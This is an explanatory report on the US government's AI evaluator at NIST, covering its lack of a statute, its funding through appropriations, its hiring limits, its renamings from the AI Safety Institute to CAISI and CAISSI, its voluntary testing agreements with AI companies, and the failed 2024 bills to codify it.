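# The legal basis, budget and staffing of the US government's AI evaluator

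## How a US federal office gets its authority, money and staff

The US government tests advanced AI models through a small office inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's bureau for measurement science. The office opened in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By October 2026, its NIST web page carried its present name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The office works mostly under voluntary agreements with the companies that build the models, and it looks for capabilities that could threaten national security, such as the ability to help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models, and it needs no agreement to test those that anyone can download.

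The evaluator (the office under any of its three names) has no statute of its own. Roll Call (2026) reported that the House Science Committee was still advancing a bill to put it into law in late June 2026. The evaluator's authority, money and staff come through its parent department, Commerce, and through NIST, the bureau between them.

### The chain of command

The evaluator's director answers to the director of NIST, who answers to the Secretary of Commerce, who answers to the President. Statute fixes only the upper part of this chain. Under the U.S. Code, the compiled federal laws, the director of NIST is also the Under Secretary of Commerce for Standards and Technology, whom the President appoints with the Senate's consent. The current director is Arvind Raman, an engineer from Purdue University whom the Senate confirmed on May 18, 2026, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing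 the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing paper for a budget hearing.

Under the same part of the Code, the NIST director reports directly to the Secretary and carries out the duties the Secretary requires. The Secretary appoints everyone else at NIST. An office that exists only as a part of NIST is subject to the same authority. No law gives the head of such an office a fixed term. Nor does any law give that person removal protection (a rule that lets a superior dismiss an official only for stated causes) beyond any that ordinary civil service rules provide.

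The authority to publish follows the same chain. The Code lets the NIST director issue public bulletins "when necessary" but does not require any. The only report the provision requires is an annual one to the Secretary.

Orders can start with the President. According to a set of staff slides, NIST (2025), Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the office's first change of name "under the direction of President Trump".

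### Authorization and appropriation

Congress controls federal offices through two kinds of law, authorizations and appropriations, and much of the argument about the evaluator depends on the difference between them. *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (Saturno, 2023), written for the Congressional Research Service, the nonpartisan staff that briefs members of Congress, explains the difference. An authorization is a statutory provision that defines what the government may do. It can establish an agency or a program, give it duties and restrict it. An appropriation lets an agency commit and pay out Treasury money for specified purposes, usually for one fiscal year, which runs from October through September.

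An authorization of appropriations is a clause that states how much money Congress may later provide, either as a figure or as "such sums as are necessary". The clause itself provides no money. If a bill "authorizes" $50 million for an office, that figure is a ceiling or a recommendation, and the office cannot spend any of it until Congress passes a separate appropriation.

The Constitution requires only the appropriation. The expectation that an authorization should come first comes from each chamber's own rules, which the House adopted in 1837 and the Senate in 1850. A House member can object to an unauthorized item in a spending bill and have it struck out, but the House can waive the rule in advance, and often no one objects.

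An office without its own statute can get money in two ways. The first way is to rely on another law. Most agencies, Saturno writes, work under a patchwork of laws, and the House counts an activity as authorized if a broad grant of power covers it. NIST has several such grants, and the evaluator operates under NIST's authority. The Future of Life Institute's *National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)*, a profile by an advocacy group that works on AI risk, lists the provisions that serve as the agency's basic authority. The second way is for Congress to appropriate the money. Once an appropriation has become law, it "carries its own authorization", in the words of the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, and the agency may spend it whether or not any earlier law created the program.

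Neither route is unusual. The Congressional Budget Office counted 971 authorizations of appropriations that had expired before fiscal year 2019, and its *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* estimated that Congress still provided at least $307 billion that year for the activities they covered. The evaluator's lack of a statute therefore does not make its work irregular, but it does leave the office vulnerable, because no law obliges anyone to keep it open or to keep it doing what it did last year. An executive order cannot fill the gap by itself, since House precedent accepts one as authorization only if it derives from a statute.

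A program can also have a statute but no money. Congress may fund an authorized program below the level named in the authorization, or at zero, even where the authorizing text reads "not less than". The agency generally cannot take money from its other accounts to make up the difference. Its legal duties remain in force, even though it cannot afford to meet them. The evaluator so far exists by executive decision. Codifying it, or putting it into statute, would make it harder to abolish but would not guarantee its funding.

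### From budget request to spending plan

Funding for the evaluator begins as a request inside NIST. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a set of slides from June, shows the steps that follow. NIST sends its request to the Department of Commerce, where the "Secretarial process" aligns it with the priorities of the department and the administration. Commerce then sends it to the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, for a second alignment. The President then sends a single budget to Congress. Legislators first see a figure for the evaluator after two layers of political appointees have approved it, and they may not be able to see what the office's own scientists first asked for.

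The House and Senate appropriations committees each write and amend a bill, negotiators reconcile the two versions, and the result goes to both chambers for a vote and then to the President for signature. The whole budget cycle takes so long that consecutive years overlap. The slides show NIST preparing its fiscal 2028 request while Congress is still working on fiscal 2027.

The resulting appropriations act divides money into broad accounts. NIST has three, and the evaluator's money is in the largest, Scientific and Technical Research and Services. In *Public Law 119–74* (2026), enacted on January 23, 2026, the U.S. Congress gave that account $1,249,239,000 for fiscal 2026. The act's paragraph on NIST does not mention the evaluator.

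A companion text, the explanatory statement, tells agencies how Congress's negotiators want them to divide the large sums. The Congressional Research Service's *Appropriations Report Language* explains that negotiators may print such a text in the *Congressional Record* when no formal conference committee has met. The chair of the House Appropriations Committee did so for fiscal 2026 in early January. A short section near the front of the act gives the statement "the same effect" on the allocation of funds as a conference committee's statement would have. This clause is standard; the fiscal 2024 act has it too (Congressional Record, 2024).

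*Regular Appropriations Acts* (Stiff, 2021), another Congressional Research Service study, explains that the explanatory statement is not law by itself, because neither chamber votes on it and the President does not sign it. In one case it describes, Congress appropriated $500,000 in 2013 for a review of how the FBI had carried out the recommendations of the 9/11 Commission, and the explanatory statement required a report on the results, covering any new evidence. Private plaintiffs sued because the report left out evidence they thought important. The court rejected their suit because only the statement, not the act, had asked for a report.

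The amounts in the statement very probably do bind the agency, however, if the act itself points to a table there and says that the money "shall" go out in the amounts listed. Stiff finds no case directly on point, but decisions in related areas and opinions from the Government Accountability Office and the Justice Department tend to support this reading. Congress included such a clause in the fiscal 2026 act for $405 million of local projects in NIST's research account, and for most of the main account of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the weather and oceans agency, which is also part of Commerce. It did not include one for the evaluator's share.

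The wording makes that share even less firm. *FY26 Appropriations*, a summary of the deal by the budget newsletter Federal Budget IQ, quotes the statement as setting aside "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement, and "up to" $10 million for work through the evaluator. NIST could therefore spend half of that $10 million on the evaluator, or none of it, without departing from the text.

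In practice agencies rarely defy these statements, if only because the same committees write next year's bill. Binding law also restricts how a department moves money. Under section 505 of the fiscal 2026 act, Commerce must notify both appropriations committees 30 days before it redirects funds to start or end a program, to reorganize or rename an office, or to cut a program's money or personnel by 5 percent. The section requires only notice. According to Federal Budget IQ, Congress also asks for the committees' prior approval in its accompanying directions, but such a direction has the same problem as the FBI report.

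The last document is the agency's spending plan, which the appropriations committees want within 45 days of enactment. The plan turns a line such as "up to $10 million" into an actual budget. Gates and Szakal show the fiscal 2026 plan going through executive branch review, so officials above NIST have a say both before and after Congress acts.

When Congress doesn't finish its bills by October, as often happens, it passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps agencies running, mostly at the previous year's level and usually without room for new activities. A resolution can last a few weeks or a whole fiscal year, as happened in 2025 for the agencies that this bill covers. Formulaic resolutions come with no explanatory language, even when they run for the full year (Congressional Research Service, 2015). A continuing resolution mostly freezes the budget of a large program that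 has its own line in the law. If an office is mentioned only in the explanatory statement, Congress issues no new instruction about it, and the department has more freedom than usual to decide what the office gets.

### Hiring and dismissal

To dismiss most employees who have served for some time, a federal agency has to give reasons and notice, and the employee can usually appeal to an outside board. The agency can dismiss probationary employees quickly, and they have few grounds for appeal. These are people it has recently hired, or in some cases recently promoted, and their probation commonly lasts one year, or two in some kinds of post. The rule exists so that managers can correct hiring mistakes, but it leaves a young office more exposed to dismissals than an old one, because so many of its staff are new. An evaluator that began hiring in earnest in 2024 would have had a good part of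 its staff on probation in early 2025.

Recruitment is difficult because AI companies pay far more than federal salary scales allow. Congress partly addressed this for NIST in 2022 by amending U.S. Code title 15, section 275. The amendment lets NIST appoint scientists, engineers and other professionals as critical technical experts without regard to the usual laws on federal appointments, job grades and pay. Their basic pay can reach a limit tied to the Vice President's salary.

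The authority covers at most 15 people across all of NIST, which also has to staff quantum computing, biotechnology and other fields. It expires on August 9, 2027, five years after enactment, and NIST can then make no new appointments under it unless Congress renews it. The Secretary holds the power to hire and set pay under the authority, so the evaluator depends on its parent department even for its best means of hiring senior specialists.

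### Three levers and independent judgment

A parent department in this position controls the office's legal existence, money and staff. Closing or renaming the evaluator is public, and if it involves redirecting funds, the department should notify the congressional committees a month ahead. Underfunding is harder to notice, because a budget line of "up to" some amount sets a maximum but no minimum, so spending less doesn't show up as a shortfall. Replacing a director or dismissing probationary staff can take just a day.

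These levers could damage the evaluator's independent judgment, meaning its ability to choose what to test and to report and publish what it finds without a superior changing the result. This is narrower than general independence. A department may set an evaluator's broad priorities or give it a small budget and still leave its findings alone. Elected governments are supposed to direct their agencies, and an office that answered to nobody would raise problems of its own. But a superior undermines the evaluator's judgment by removing a model from the test list because the result might be unwelcome, softening a conclusion, or holding back a finished report.

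Staff who know that their director can be removed overnight may drop an awkward test before anyone asks them to, and that decision won't appear in any budget table or personnel record.

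## An institute created and renamed by executive decision, 2023 to 2026

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. His administration announced the US AI Safety Institute, which would help carry out the order, on November 1, according to *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), a note to clients from the law firm Akin Gump. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Vice President Kamala Harris were attending an international summit on AI safety in Britain at the time, and the institute was to work with its British counterpart.

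The announcement by the Department of Commerce (2023) gave the institute three jobs. It would help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of AI models, help develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and provide environments where researchers could test models for new risks and work on known harms. A day later, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), a notice in the government's official journal, set up a consortium of outside organizations to support the work. The consortium had about 280 members within a year.

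According to the founding announcement, the Commerce Department set up the institute through NIST to support duties that Biden's order assigned to the department. A 2024 release about senior staff, the department's *Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute Leadership Team*, adds that this happened "at the direction of President Biden". The institute therefore came from a presidential instruction and a departmental decision, although news reports often say that the order established it. The order did supply much of the institute's work. A later president could take away that work by revoking the order, but the office would stay open until somebody decided to close it.

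### What the existing statutes require

An executive order can tell a department to do only what the law already allows. NIST's authority over AI comes mainly from the NIST Act, the agency's basic law, and the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on January 1, 2021, as part of a much larger act. According to the notes in the U.S. Code, the 2020 act created a new chapter on national AI policy and added section 278h-1 to title 15, among the provisions that govern NIST. That section gives the agency its specific mandate on AI.

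It provides that NIST "shall" advance standards, guidelines and methods for AI and support work on managing AI risks. NIST's director "may" also support research on measuring AI systems and enter into cooperative research agreements. The law firm Wiley Rein (2026), in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, describes NIST's job similarly, as developing voluntary AI standards, guidelines, best practices and risk-management frameworks with industry and others.

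Neither part names the institute or any other office for testing advanced models, but the permissions are broad enough that Commerce could lawfully open one without a new act of Congress. The duties belong to NIST as a whole, and it published the best-known product of this mandate, the AI Risk Management Framework, in January 2023, ten months before the institute existed. In a March 2026 slide deck on its AI programs, NIST (2026) lists the evaluator beside the Information Technology Laboratory, an older and permanent part of the agency. If a Secretary closed the evaluator and left AI standards to that laboratory, NIST could still meet its duties under section 278h-1.

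NIST is not a regulator, and the statutes that set out its AI mandate give it no power to compel companies to do anything, including hand over a model.

### The first testing agreements

The institute therefore needed the companies' consent, which it first obtained on August 29, 2024, from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, a separate memorandum of understanding with each company set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after their public release. The institute and each company would also work together on research into evaluating capabilities and risks and reducing those risks. The institute planned to work closely with the British institute to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements.

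A memorandum of understanding usually records what the parties intend to do and, depending on its wording, often creates no obligation a court would enforce. The NIST announcement mentions no penalty for a company that withholds a model. It ties the evaluations to Biden's order and to voluntary commitments that leading developers had already made to his administration.

At the time, Commerce also had a compulsory source of information, separate from the institute's tests. According to the Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024), the department was using the Defense Production Act to require reports from developers of the most powerful systems. The Act is a 1950 law that gives the President some control over private industry for national defense. Companies had reported their plans to train powerful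 models, the large computing clusters they owned, and the results of their red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule to make these reports quarterly.

The government could demand the results of a company's own tests, but its scientists could run their own tests only if the company agreed. Running its own tests gives an evaluator more information, because it can choose the test and see the raw output, but this depends on the company remaining willing to take part.

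By the order's first anniversary, the institute had finished its first pre-deployment test of a new model. Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum then enlarged its role. According to the Center for AI Policy's *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute* (2024), the institute became the government's primary point of contact with private AI developers for voluntary testing before and after release. It was also to test at least two frontier models within 180 days, write testing guidance for developers, establish benchmarks, and report its findings to the President's national security adviser and other agencies.

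The institute had large responsibilities but still no statute authorizing it. The center, an advocacy group, published its article on November 7, 2024, two days after Donald Trump won the presidential election. It argued that because an agency-level administrative change had created the institute, "simple department-level action" could change its scope or eliminate it. Top AI developers had joined the group in asking Congress to authorize the institute.

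### Revocation and the first new name

Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day in office. This removed the duties the institute had been set up to support and the instruction behind the compulsory company reports. It did not close the institute or cancel its memorandums with OpenAI and Anthropic, because these had a separate, though weak, basis in NIST's general authority and the companies' consent.

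The office spent the next four months without a clear mandate. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported on May 29 that the office had been bracing for changes since the inauguration and had been left out of an AI summit in Paris. The administration was then considering a name that kept the word "safety". An early draft of the press release gave the office largely the same responsibilities as before, including international work.

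The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), dated June 3, announced his plans to "reform" the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from the name. The press statement also announced a new mission, and its title called the center "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". A week later, NIST told its advisory committee that the center would continue to operate within the agency.

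According to CIO Dive, Lutnick said the change would use Commerce's scientific and industrial expertise to understand fast-developing systems and find vulnerabilities in American and foreign ones. He also complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that, at an awards ceremony the week before, he explained the office's purpose by saying that people want somewhere to ask whether anyone has checked a model and whether it is safe. He added, "we're not going to regulate it."

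The institute had worked by agreement from the start and never had the power to limit what a company built, so the complaint about regulation fits it poorly. The closest thing to regulation in this area was compulsory reporting to Commerce, and the order requiring it had not been in force since January. In this respect, the announcement changed the office's public description more than its powers.

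The institute's assignments changed, although much of its supposedly new mission predated the renaming. CAISI's role as industry's "primary point of contact" in government closely resembled the role that Biden's security memorandum had given the institute eight months earlier. The focus on national security threats was also older. When Commerce announced Paul Christiano as the institute's head of AI safety in 2024, it said his tests would focus on "capabilities of national security concern". CAISI also kept the voluntary agreements.

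The 2025 mission description also dropped work on authenticating content, reducing algorithmic discrimination and protecting privacy, which Akin Gump's note on the founding had listed as part of the 2023 mission. It focused instead on "demonstrable risks" to national security and added assessments of rival countries' AI systems, including a search for hidden backdoors and foreign influence. CAISI was also to represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and help secure American dominance of international standards. These last two tasks are closer to trade policy than to measurement. An office that argues abroad against regulation of American models may find it awkward to publish evidence that one of them is dangerous.

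Observers disagreed about how much had changed. In an opinion piece that July, Carvao (2025), writing from Harvard's Kennedy School, argued that the renaming marked a move away from long-term risk and public accountability, towards innovation, speed and global competition. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that lobbies on AI policy, said in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (MacKenzie) that the institute's core mission was continuing under a new name, with support from both parties. He said Congress now had to give the office enough resources and authority.

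What the office did next gives both of them some support. CDO Magazine's *AI Safety Institute Renamed as Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reported that the center would go on evaluating the capabilities and risks of AI systems. It did so, and published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. But its declared priorities moved in the direction Carvao had described. The March 2026 slides give CAISI five focus areas:

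- the spread of AI through the American economy
- international conditions that favor the adoption of American AI
- competition with China
- the secure deployment of American AI
- the protection of American AI from adversaries

Testing American models before release could come under secure deployment, but the slides do not list it as a priority of its own.

### The agreements of May 2026 and the right to refuse

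Pre-release testing became prominent again two months later, in May 2026, when Commerce announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It later removed the notice from its website. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that the agreements allowed the government to evaluate models before public release, assess them again afterwards and do related research. The article called this a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first. A day earlier, reports had appeared that the administration was considering stricter oversight of new models.

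OpenAI and Anthropic were still taking part, under updated memorandums. Commerce said it had renegotiated them to reflect the Secretary's directives to CAISI and the President's AI Action Plan. The White House published the plan on July 23, 2025, following an order on removing barriers to AI that Trump had signed that January, according to a House Science Committee (2026) hearing paper. In Axios's account, Commerce did not say what the new terms were. The institute's footing is flexible enough that a change of policy at the top of the department led to new terms with two of the world's leading AI companies, and neither Congress nor a court had to approve them.

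A company may refuse to sign such an agreement. It may also decline to submit a particular model, unless its own agreement requires it to do so. Nothing in the public announcements suggests that the government could force a company to comply, and NIST still describes the agreements as voluntary.

Two presidential initiatives later in 2026 called for more cooperation but did not take away this freedom. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reported that a June order "encourages" developers of advanced AI to give the government, and some operators of critical infrastructure, 30 days of access before release. Earlier drafts had set the period at 90 days. In September, the heads of the largest AI and technology companies signed a pact with Trump that called for strong internal controls and outside auditors. According to TechSpot's *Trump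 unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026), the pact was only "morally binding". It mentioned no consequences for breaking it. Companies could apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private, so a developer could probably honor the pact without sending anything to the government's evaluator.

A company's refusal to cooperate cannot stop the evaluator from testing a model that anyone can download. A company that wants federal customers also has a reason to cooperate, because CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, to support AI evaluation during procurement. Commercial and political pressure may be enough to persuade a company that sells to the government and wants good relations with the White House. That pressure is less dependable when a test could delay an important release, which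 is when the evaluator's access matters most.

### From CAISI to CAISSI

The second name change came with a government-wide change in terminology. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directed executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in correspondence, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. By the following day, NIST had retitled its main web page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017).

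The evaluator became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) at about the same time. The name was in use by October 12, when it appeared in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Commerce or NIST most likely changed it in the two weeks after the order, to comply with it. The timing and wording support this, though they do not settle who chose the name. Simply replacing "AI" with "SI" would have produced a "Center for SI Standards and Innovation", but the new name also puts innovation before standards.

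The order did not change the subject of the office's work. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, notes that the order defines Super Intelligence by pointing to the existing definition of artificial intelligence in the U.S. Code. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set. The technology industry usually uses "superintelligence" much more narrowly, to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. CAISSI's name therefore suggests that it specializes in future systems, but its remit still covers the AI models that companies sell today.

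The mission statement hardly changed either. The passages on working with other agencies and opposing foreign regulation are nearly word for word those of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". Work already under way continued. NIST has since issued a CAISSI draft on how to measure "uplift", how much a model adds to what a person could do without it, and will take public comments until February 22, 2027.

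The law firm Wiley Rein points out that an order of this kind cannot itself change existing statutes, regulations, contracts or grants, which keep their wording until someone with the proper authority amends them. The President's science adviser is to propose a legal definition of SI, and the firm expects the proposals to affect several laws, possibly including the authorizations for NIST's work on AI standards. Only Congress can amend those laws. The administration could rename the evaluator within days because no statute contained the old name, though bills to codify the office have been before Congress since 2024.

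### Redirection and survival

CAISSI sits at the bottom of a chain of command that runs from the President through the Commerce Department and NIST. An independent office in American government normally has a statute that places it outside a cabinet department, protects its leaders from removal, or both. CAISSI has neither safeguard, so the Associated Press misdescribed its legal position in November 2026 when it called CAISSI "an independent division of the Commerce Department" in a story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The same story reports that the head of NIST is also CAISSI's acting director, and that CAISSI's officials have been asked to report informally to the White House.

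The phrase may have meant only that CAISI is a distinct unit. CAISI can also claim to be independent in that it does not belong to the companies whose models it tests. Chris Fall, then its director, spoke of "independent, rigorous measurement science" when Commerce announced the May 2026 agreements. Independence from industry is valuable, but it does not protect CAISI from its own department.

The record since 2023 largely bears out the Center for AI Policy's warning. Political leaders changed the office's name twice, rewrote its mission by announcement, added the promotion of American technology to its tasks, and renegotiated its agreements to suit a new policy, none of which required a vote in Congress. The Center also warned that a department could abolish the office just as easily, but that has not happened. Although the institute was closely identified with Biden, and on his first day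 Trump revoked the order it served, Trump's administration kept the office and later gave it agreements with three more companies.

The institute probably survived partly because it had no statute. The new administration could keep the testing program and discard the parts it disliked, so it had less reason to close the whole office. The lack of a statute also let the office resume pre-release testing in 2026 without waiting for new legislation. A law that fixed the 2023 mission in detail might have preserved more of the original work on paper, but it could also have made the institute a target for repeal.

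Political conditions explain the office's survival after the change of party better than any legal protection does. Developers wanted it to exist, members of both parties supported it, and the new Secretary had his own use for it. Nobody with the power to close it is known to have seriously tried, so its survival does not show whether it could withstand a Secretary who wanted it gone.

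## The Future of AI Innovation Act, 2024 and 2026

The main bill that would have given the evaluator a basis in statute while Biden was president was the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (S. 4178). Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who then chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced it with Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, on April 18, 2024, when the institute was less than six months old. The text that the committee later sent to the full Senate lists four Democrats, four Republicans and an independent as sponsors.

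### The April 2024 text

The original bill required the Under Secretary of Commerce for Standards and Technology, who is also the director of NIST, to establish an "Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute" within a year. The Under Secretary would appoint the institute's director, who would report directly to the Under Secretary. The bill set no term of office for the institute's director and no limit on the director's dismissal.

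S. 4178 would, however, have let the director hire full-time staff, sign contracts and grants, and use NIST's special authority to appoint critical technical experts. It would also have doubled the cap on those appointments to 30. The director could have accepted gifts from public and private sources, subject to ethics rules and a ban on money from foreign governments. Gifts would have given the office some income that neither Congress nor the department had to approve, but they could also have made it dependent on its donors. The obvious donors would have included AI companies and people who had grown rich from them.

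The bill listed twenty functions for the institute, including research on how to measure the safety, security, capabilities and interpretability of AI models. The institute would regularly evaluate models' capabilities, with red-teaming where the director thought it appropriate. It would also study how foundation models (large general-purpose models that other products build on) affect those products, and write guidelines for agencies to track harmful incidents. A separate program, run through the institute's director, would let developers voluntarily submit foundation models for testing. The heads of NIST and the Energy Department could publish the findings for a general audience if they considered it appropriate.

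The bill gave NIST no new enforcement powers, and its testing program could not force anyone to disclose trade secrets. The bill also did not specify an amount of funding for the institute.

### The committee's substitute

The Commerce Committee took up the bill on July 31, 2024, after several postponements. The day before, Axios' *Senate Commerce leaders splinter on AI* (2024) reported that Ted Cruz of Texas, the committee's senior Republican, had filed dozens of amendments to the bills on the agenda. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Executive Session* (2024), the official record of the meeting, shows that members replaced the entire text of S. 4178 with a substitute by Cantwell and Young, amended the substitute, and approved the bill by voice vote.

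The substitute would have given the institute a firmer place in law. It would have added a section 22B to the NIST Act, directly after the section that holds NIST's existing AI mandate, and given NIST 90 days to set up the institute instead of a year. But it dropped the clause on the institute's director, along with the director's powers to hire staff, make agreements and accept gifts, and left all the important powers with the director of NIST. The reported text mentions the post only in a provision that bars several officials, including "the Director of the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute", from using the Energy Department's money.

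The committee's substitute cut the twenty functions to seven. The institute would still assess AI systems, using public information or information that companies volunteered, and it would "support" red-teaming. The substitute dropped the duty to carry out regular capability evaluations, and its guidelines were for "reliable and secure" development and use of AI instead of "safe" development and use. The voluntary tests of foundation models became a joint program of NIST and the Energy Department that would expire after seven years. The substitute gave the institute's director no role in that program and did not mention public reports.

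New provisions would protect companies that cooperated. Any material that a company deemed confidential would be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. Only the company and the institute could have access to it. The NIST director could choose to release "aggregated, deidentified information".

The substitute still specified no amount for the institute. It created a nonprofit foundation that could raise private money for NIST as a whole, and let NIST transfer between $500,000 and $1.25 million a year to it. The Congressional Budget Office's *Legislation Ordered Reported by the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation* (2024) does not estimate the bill's cost in future appropriations, so senators had no official figure for the cost of a permanent institute.

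Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, reported that several of Cruz's amendments passed, including the one that became section 304. Section 304 required the President to issue a directive, within seven days of enactment, prohibiting federal policies or guidance that encouraged any of 13 listed ideas. Some were general claims about race and sex, such as the idea that the United States is fundamentally racist or sexist. Others concerned AI directly, such as the idea that developers should design systems to prevent disparate impacts on protected groups, or assess such impacts before deployment.

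This would have affected the institute's own work, because AI evaluation normally includes guidance on testing for bias, and NIST had already published some. A statute can protect an evaluator from its department, but it can also restrict what the evaluator may recommend. Here, the only firm instruction about the content of the institute's guidance was a prohibition.

### The House counterpart

The House Science Committee had its own bill, the *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (H.R. 9497). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it with another Republican and two Democrats on September 9, 2024. According to Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space, and Technology Committee*, members approved an amended version by voice vote two days later.

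The bill called the office the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. House members from both parties were willing to drop "safety" from the name nine months before Lutnick did, although the word still appeared throughout the bill as introduced. The Under Secretary or a designee would have served as director, which would have tied the office even more closely to NIST's leadership than the original Senate bill did.

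H.R. 9497 was more specific than the Senate version in other ways. It authorized $10 million for fiscal 2025, about as much as Congress has since set aside for the evaluator in a year, and required an annual report to Congress on the center's budget and priorities. It directed the Under Secretary to assess how AI systems could create risks for economic or national security. It also barred federal, state, local and tribal agencies from regulating a company using information the company had shared for these purposes.

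The bill required NIST to set up the center only "subject to the availability of appropriations", and the section would expire after six years. The bill also contained a scientific integrity clause that neither Senate version had.

### The case for a statute

Codifying the institute had broad support. In October 2024 more than 60 companies, nonprofits and universities signed a letter asking Congress to codify it before the end of the year. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Policy among that bill's supporters. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft had endorsed the Senate bill in July, according to Transformer.

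The most urgent argument for the bill was that it would protect the institute from being closed. Trump had promised to repeal Biden's executive order, and NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation* reported that lawmakers were trying to make the institute permanent before he took office. The Secretary of Commerce could close the institute alone, but a law stating that NIST "shall establish" it would have created a duty that only Congress could remove.

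Supporters also argued that appropriators favor offices that Congress has authorized. This argument has some merit, because a committee that has written an office's statute has a reason to defend its budget. But the institute could already get money under NIST's general authority, and the Senate bill did little to help because it specified no funding amount. The House bill specified an amount, but only for a single year and at roughly the level the office would get without a statute.

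The companies had their own reasons to support the two bills, which kept testing voluntary and included no new enforcement powers. The Senate substitute also let firms decide what was confidential. A permanent federal office on those terms would give them a predictable partner in government and voluntary standards they could help write. Their support shows that the companies that would be tested found the bills acceptable, but it is little evidence of whether the office would have been a demanding evaluator.

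### Opposition and the failure of December 2024

Cruz had tried to replace the whole bill in July. His amendment would have imposed a ten-year moratorium on AI regulations of the kind found in Biden's order or in the AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles the White House published in 2022. It would also have required Congress to approve every major AI rule from the Commerce Department. No other senator supported the amendment, according to Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024). Cruz said he saw the AI bills as an extension of the Biden administration's and the Democrats' regulatory approach.

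This was a weak objection to the text. The bill gave no one power to regulate, and the House version even stopped regulators from using what companies had shared. Young said no one had ever offered a substantive objection to the policy.

Axios reported in July that a senior Republican Senate aide had raised the problem of regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the officials who are supposed to oversee it. The aide pointed to people who had moved from technology companies into government jobs on AI. An evaluator that recruits from the companies it tests, needs their consent to test and lets them decide what stays confidential is open to that criticism. The substitute addressed part of it with yearly audits of outside fellows who work for agencies and of who pays them, but Cruz's moratorium would not have addressed the rest.

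After the November election, supporters looked for a must-pass bill to which they could attach theirs. NOTUS reported that members of both parties were optimistic, especially Republicans, and named the annual defense authorization act as a possibility. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, and Chuck Schumer, the Democratic Senate majority leader, were negotiating a package of AI measures to attach to must-pass legislation.

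The package never materialized. When negotiators released the defense bill in early December, Axios' *What's inside the FY25 NDAA for tech* (2024) reported that few AI provisions had made it in. One of those few, which Congress put into law that month, established an AI Security Center within the National Security Agency, the government's signals intelligence service.

Schumer blamed Senate Republicans. He said that he and Johnson had agreed to finish AI legislation before the end of the year, but that the Republican senators walked away from more than a year of work after the election. He had an obvious interest in blaming them, but Axios's own reporting supported a similar explanation. It said a few Republican hold-outs in the Senate, including Cruz, had kept several AI measures out of must-pass bills, and it named the Future of AI Innovation Act as an example of a bill Cruz opposed.

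A small group could do this because negotiators usually avoid adding a measure to such packages if leading members of the committee responsible for it object, and Cruz was about to become that committee's chairman. Other Republicans also had less reason to hurry, because in January their party would control the Senate and the presidency as well as the House, and could write the bill it wanted.

Cantwell formally reported S. 4178 to the Senate on December 18, more than four months after the committee's vote. The Lobby News' bill-tracking page, *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024*, records that she reported it without a written report and that it went onto the Senate's calendar, the list of measures ready for debate. The bill got no further. With just days left, the Senate could realistically have passed it only by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block.

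The House bill was no closer to passing, and the full House never voted on it. The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate for the bill, *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024), also went to Congress on December 18. On December 19, House Republicans released a second version of a year-end spending package, this time with Trump's endorsement. Axios' *Tech measures are not in the new CR* (2024) reported that they had removed the technology bills attached to the first version, and described the package as one of the last chances to pass any. Both bills on the institute died when that Congress ended in early January.

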